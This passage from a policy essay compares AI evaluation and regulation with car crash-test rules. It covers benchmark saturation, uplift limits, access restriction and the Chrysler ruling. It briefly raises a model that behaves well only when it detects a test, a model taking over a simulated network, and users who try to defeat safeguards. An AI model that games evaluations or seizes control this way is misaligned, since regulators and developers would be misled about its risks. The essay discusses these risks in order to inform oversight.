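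Jackson and colleagues note that no one can show a risk model is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, but the model is meant to prevent those outcomes. They suggest partial checks, such as testing one link in the chain in a laboratory trial or varying an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes. These checks can expose a bad model, but passing them does not validate the whole chain. Crash researchers were in a better position because real crashes continued to provide outcomes for comparison.

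AI tests also become outdated much faster than crash test dummies. The Hybrid III dummy has been in FMVSS 208 for 40 years. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the test lost much of its difficulty in less than two years.

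When every new car passes a crash test, people are safer and the dummy can still detect a hard blow, but a test of dangerous AI abilities on which every model gets full marks can no longer show how much more the newest one can do. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known cybersecurity benchmark because leading models already scored about 93 percent. For AI that speeds up AI research, they instead propose a threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the previous trend for three months. This measure would not reach a maximum in the same way, although it still needs benchmarks that the latest models have not mastered. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, would fall well short of the proposed threshold, although Anthropic considers its own threshold met.

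Finally, the harm from an AI model depends heavily on who can use it. Drivers affect car safety too, which is why FMVSS 208 tests cars with and without belts. But some AI users try to defeat safeguards, which few drivers do with air bags. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a company would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep the added cyber harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year. Whether identity checks and monitoring can do that depends on the company as much as the model, so regulators can't find out by testing the model alone.

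### Wait for better measures, or start with these?

A government could wait for validated measures before setting binding limits on AI, or it could use imperfect measures and improve them. If it waits, it won't penalise a company or clear a dangerous model because of a bad test.

The academic debate of 2025 was mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence. They favour encouraging tests before release, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed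 regulation by demanding more evidence. They propose starting with rules that make companies produce the evidence.

Both groups want governments to require or encourage better information now, so they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither answers the harder question of when a test result should be able to stop a release.

The Chrysler judges split over a similar question. The majority would not let NHTSA enforce injury limits until it had properly specified the dummy, while Judge Miller thought the dummy and the air bag could develop together. The majority's concern clearly applies to a legal limit on uplift. If one trial gives a ratio of 2.53 and another gives 1.82, compliance with a limit of 2 would depend on the choice of trial. But the concern is much weaker for a duty to run tests, publish the results, report incidents or admit outside assessors, because a regulator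 can check whether a company has done these things without a validated risk curve.

Miller's argument against waiting is stronger for AI than it was for cars. NHTSA needed only eight months to specify a better dummy. Nobody can promise a validated measure of the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic in that time, and full validation might require such a pandemic to happen. Requiring a validated measure before setting a limit could therefore postpone the limit forever.

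Starting with imperfect measures can be dangerous. The unbelted test with an average-male dummy encouraged the powerful air bags that killed children. NHTSA could correct that mistake because investigators could see who had died and how. If a flawed AI test rewarded models for behaving well only when they detected the test, the error might stay hidden for longer. Regulators can realistically plan to improve their measures later only if incident reports and assessors inside the companies can reveal the measures' flaws.

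A sensible compromise is to let a bad result trigger action without treating a good result as proof of safety. If a model takes over the simulated network even once, its developer should have to strengthen its safeguards or show why the existing ones are sufficient. Ten failed attempts should not exempt the model from further scrutiny. A false alarm would still waste time and money, but that is easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model.

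The regulator would have to set the test's software, budget and scoring in advance, as the majority in *Chrysler* would have wanted, but also be able to replace the test quickly. NHTSA took almost 11 years to adopt a new jacket for one dummy, and an AI test could become obsolete several times in that period.
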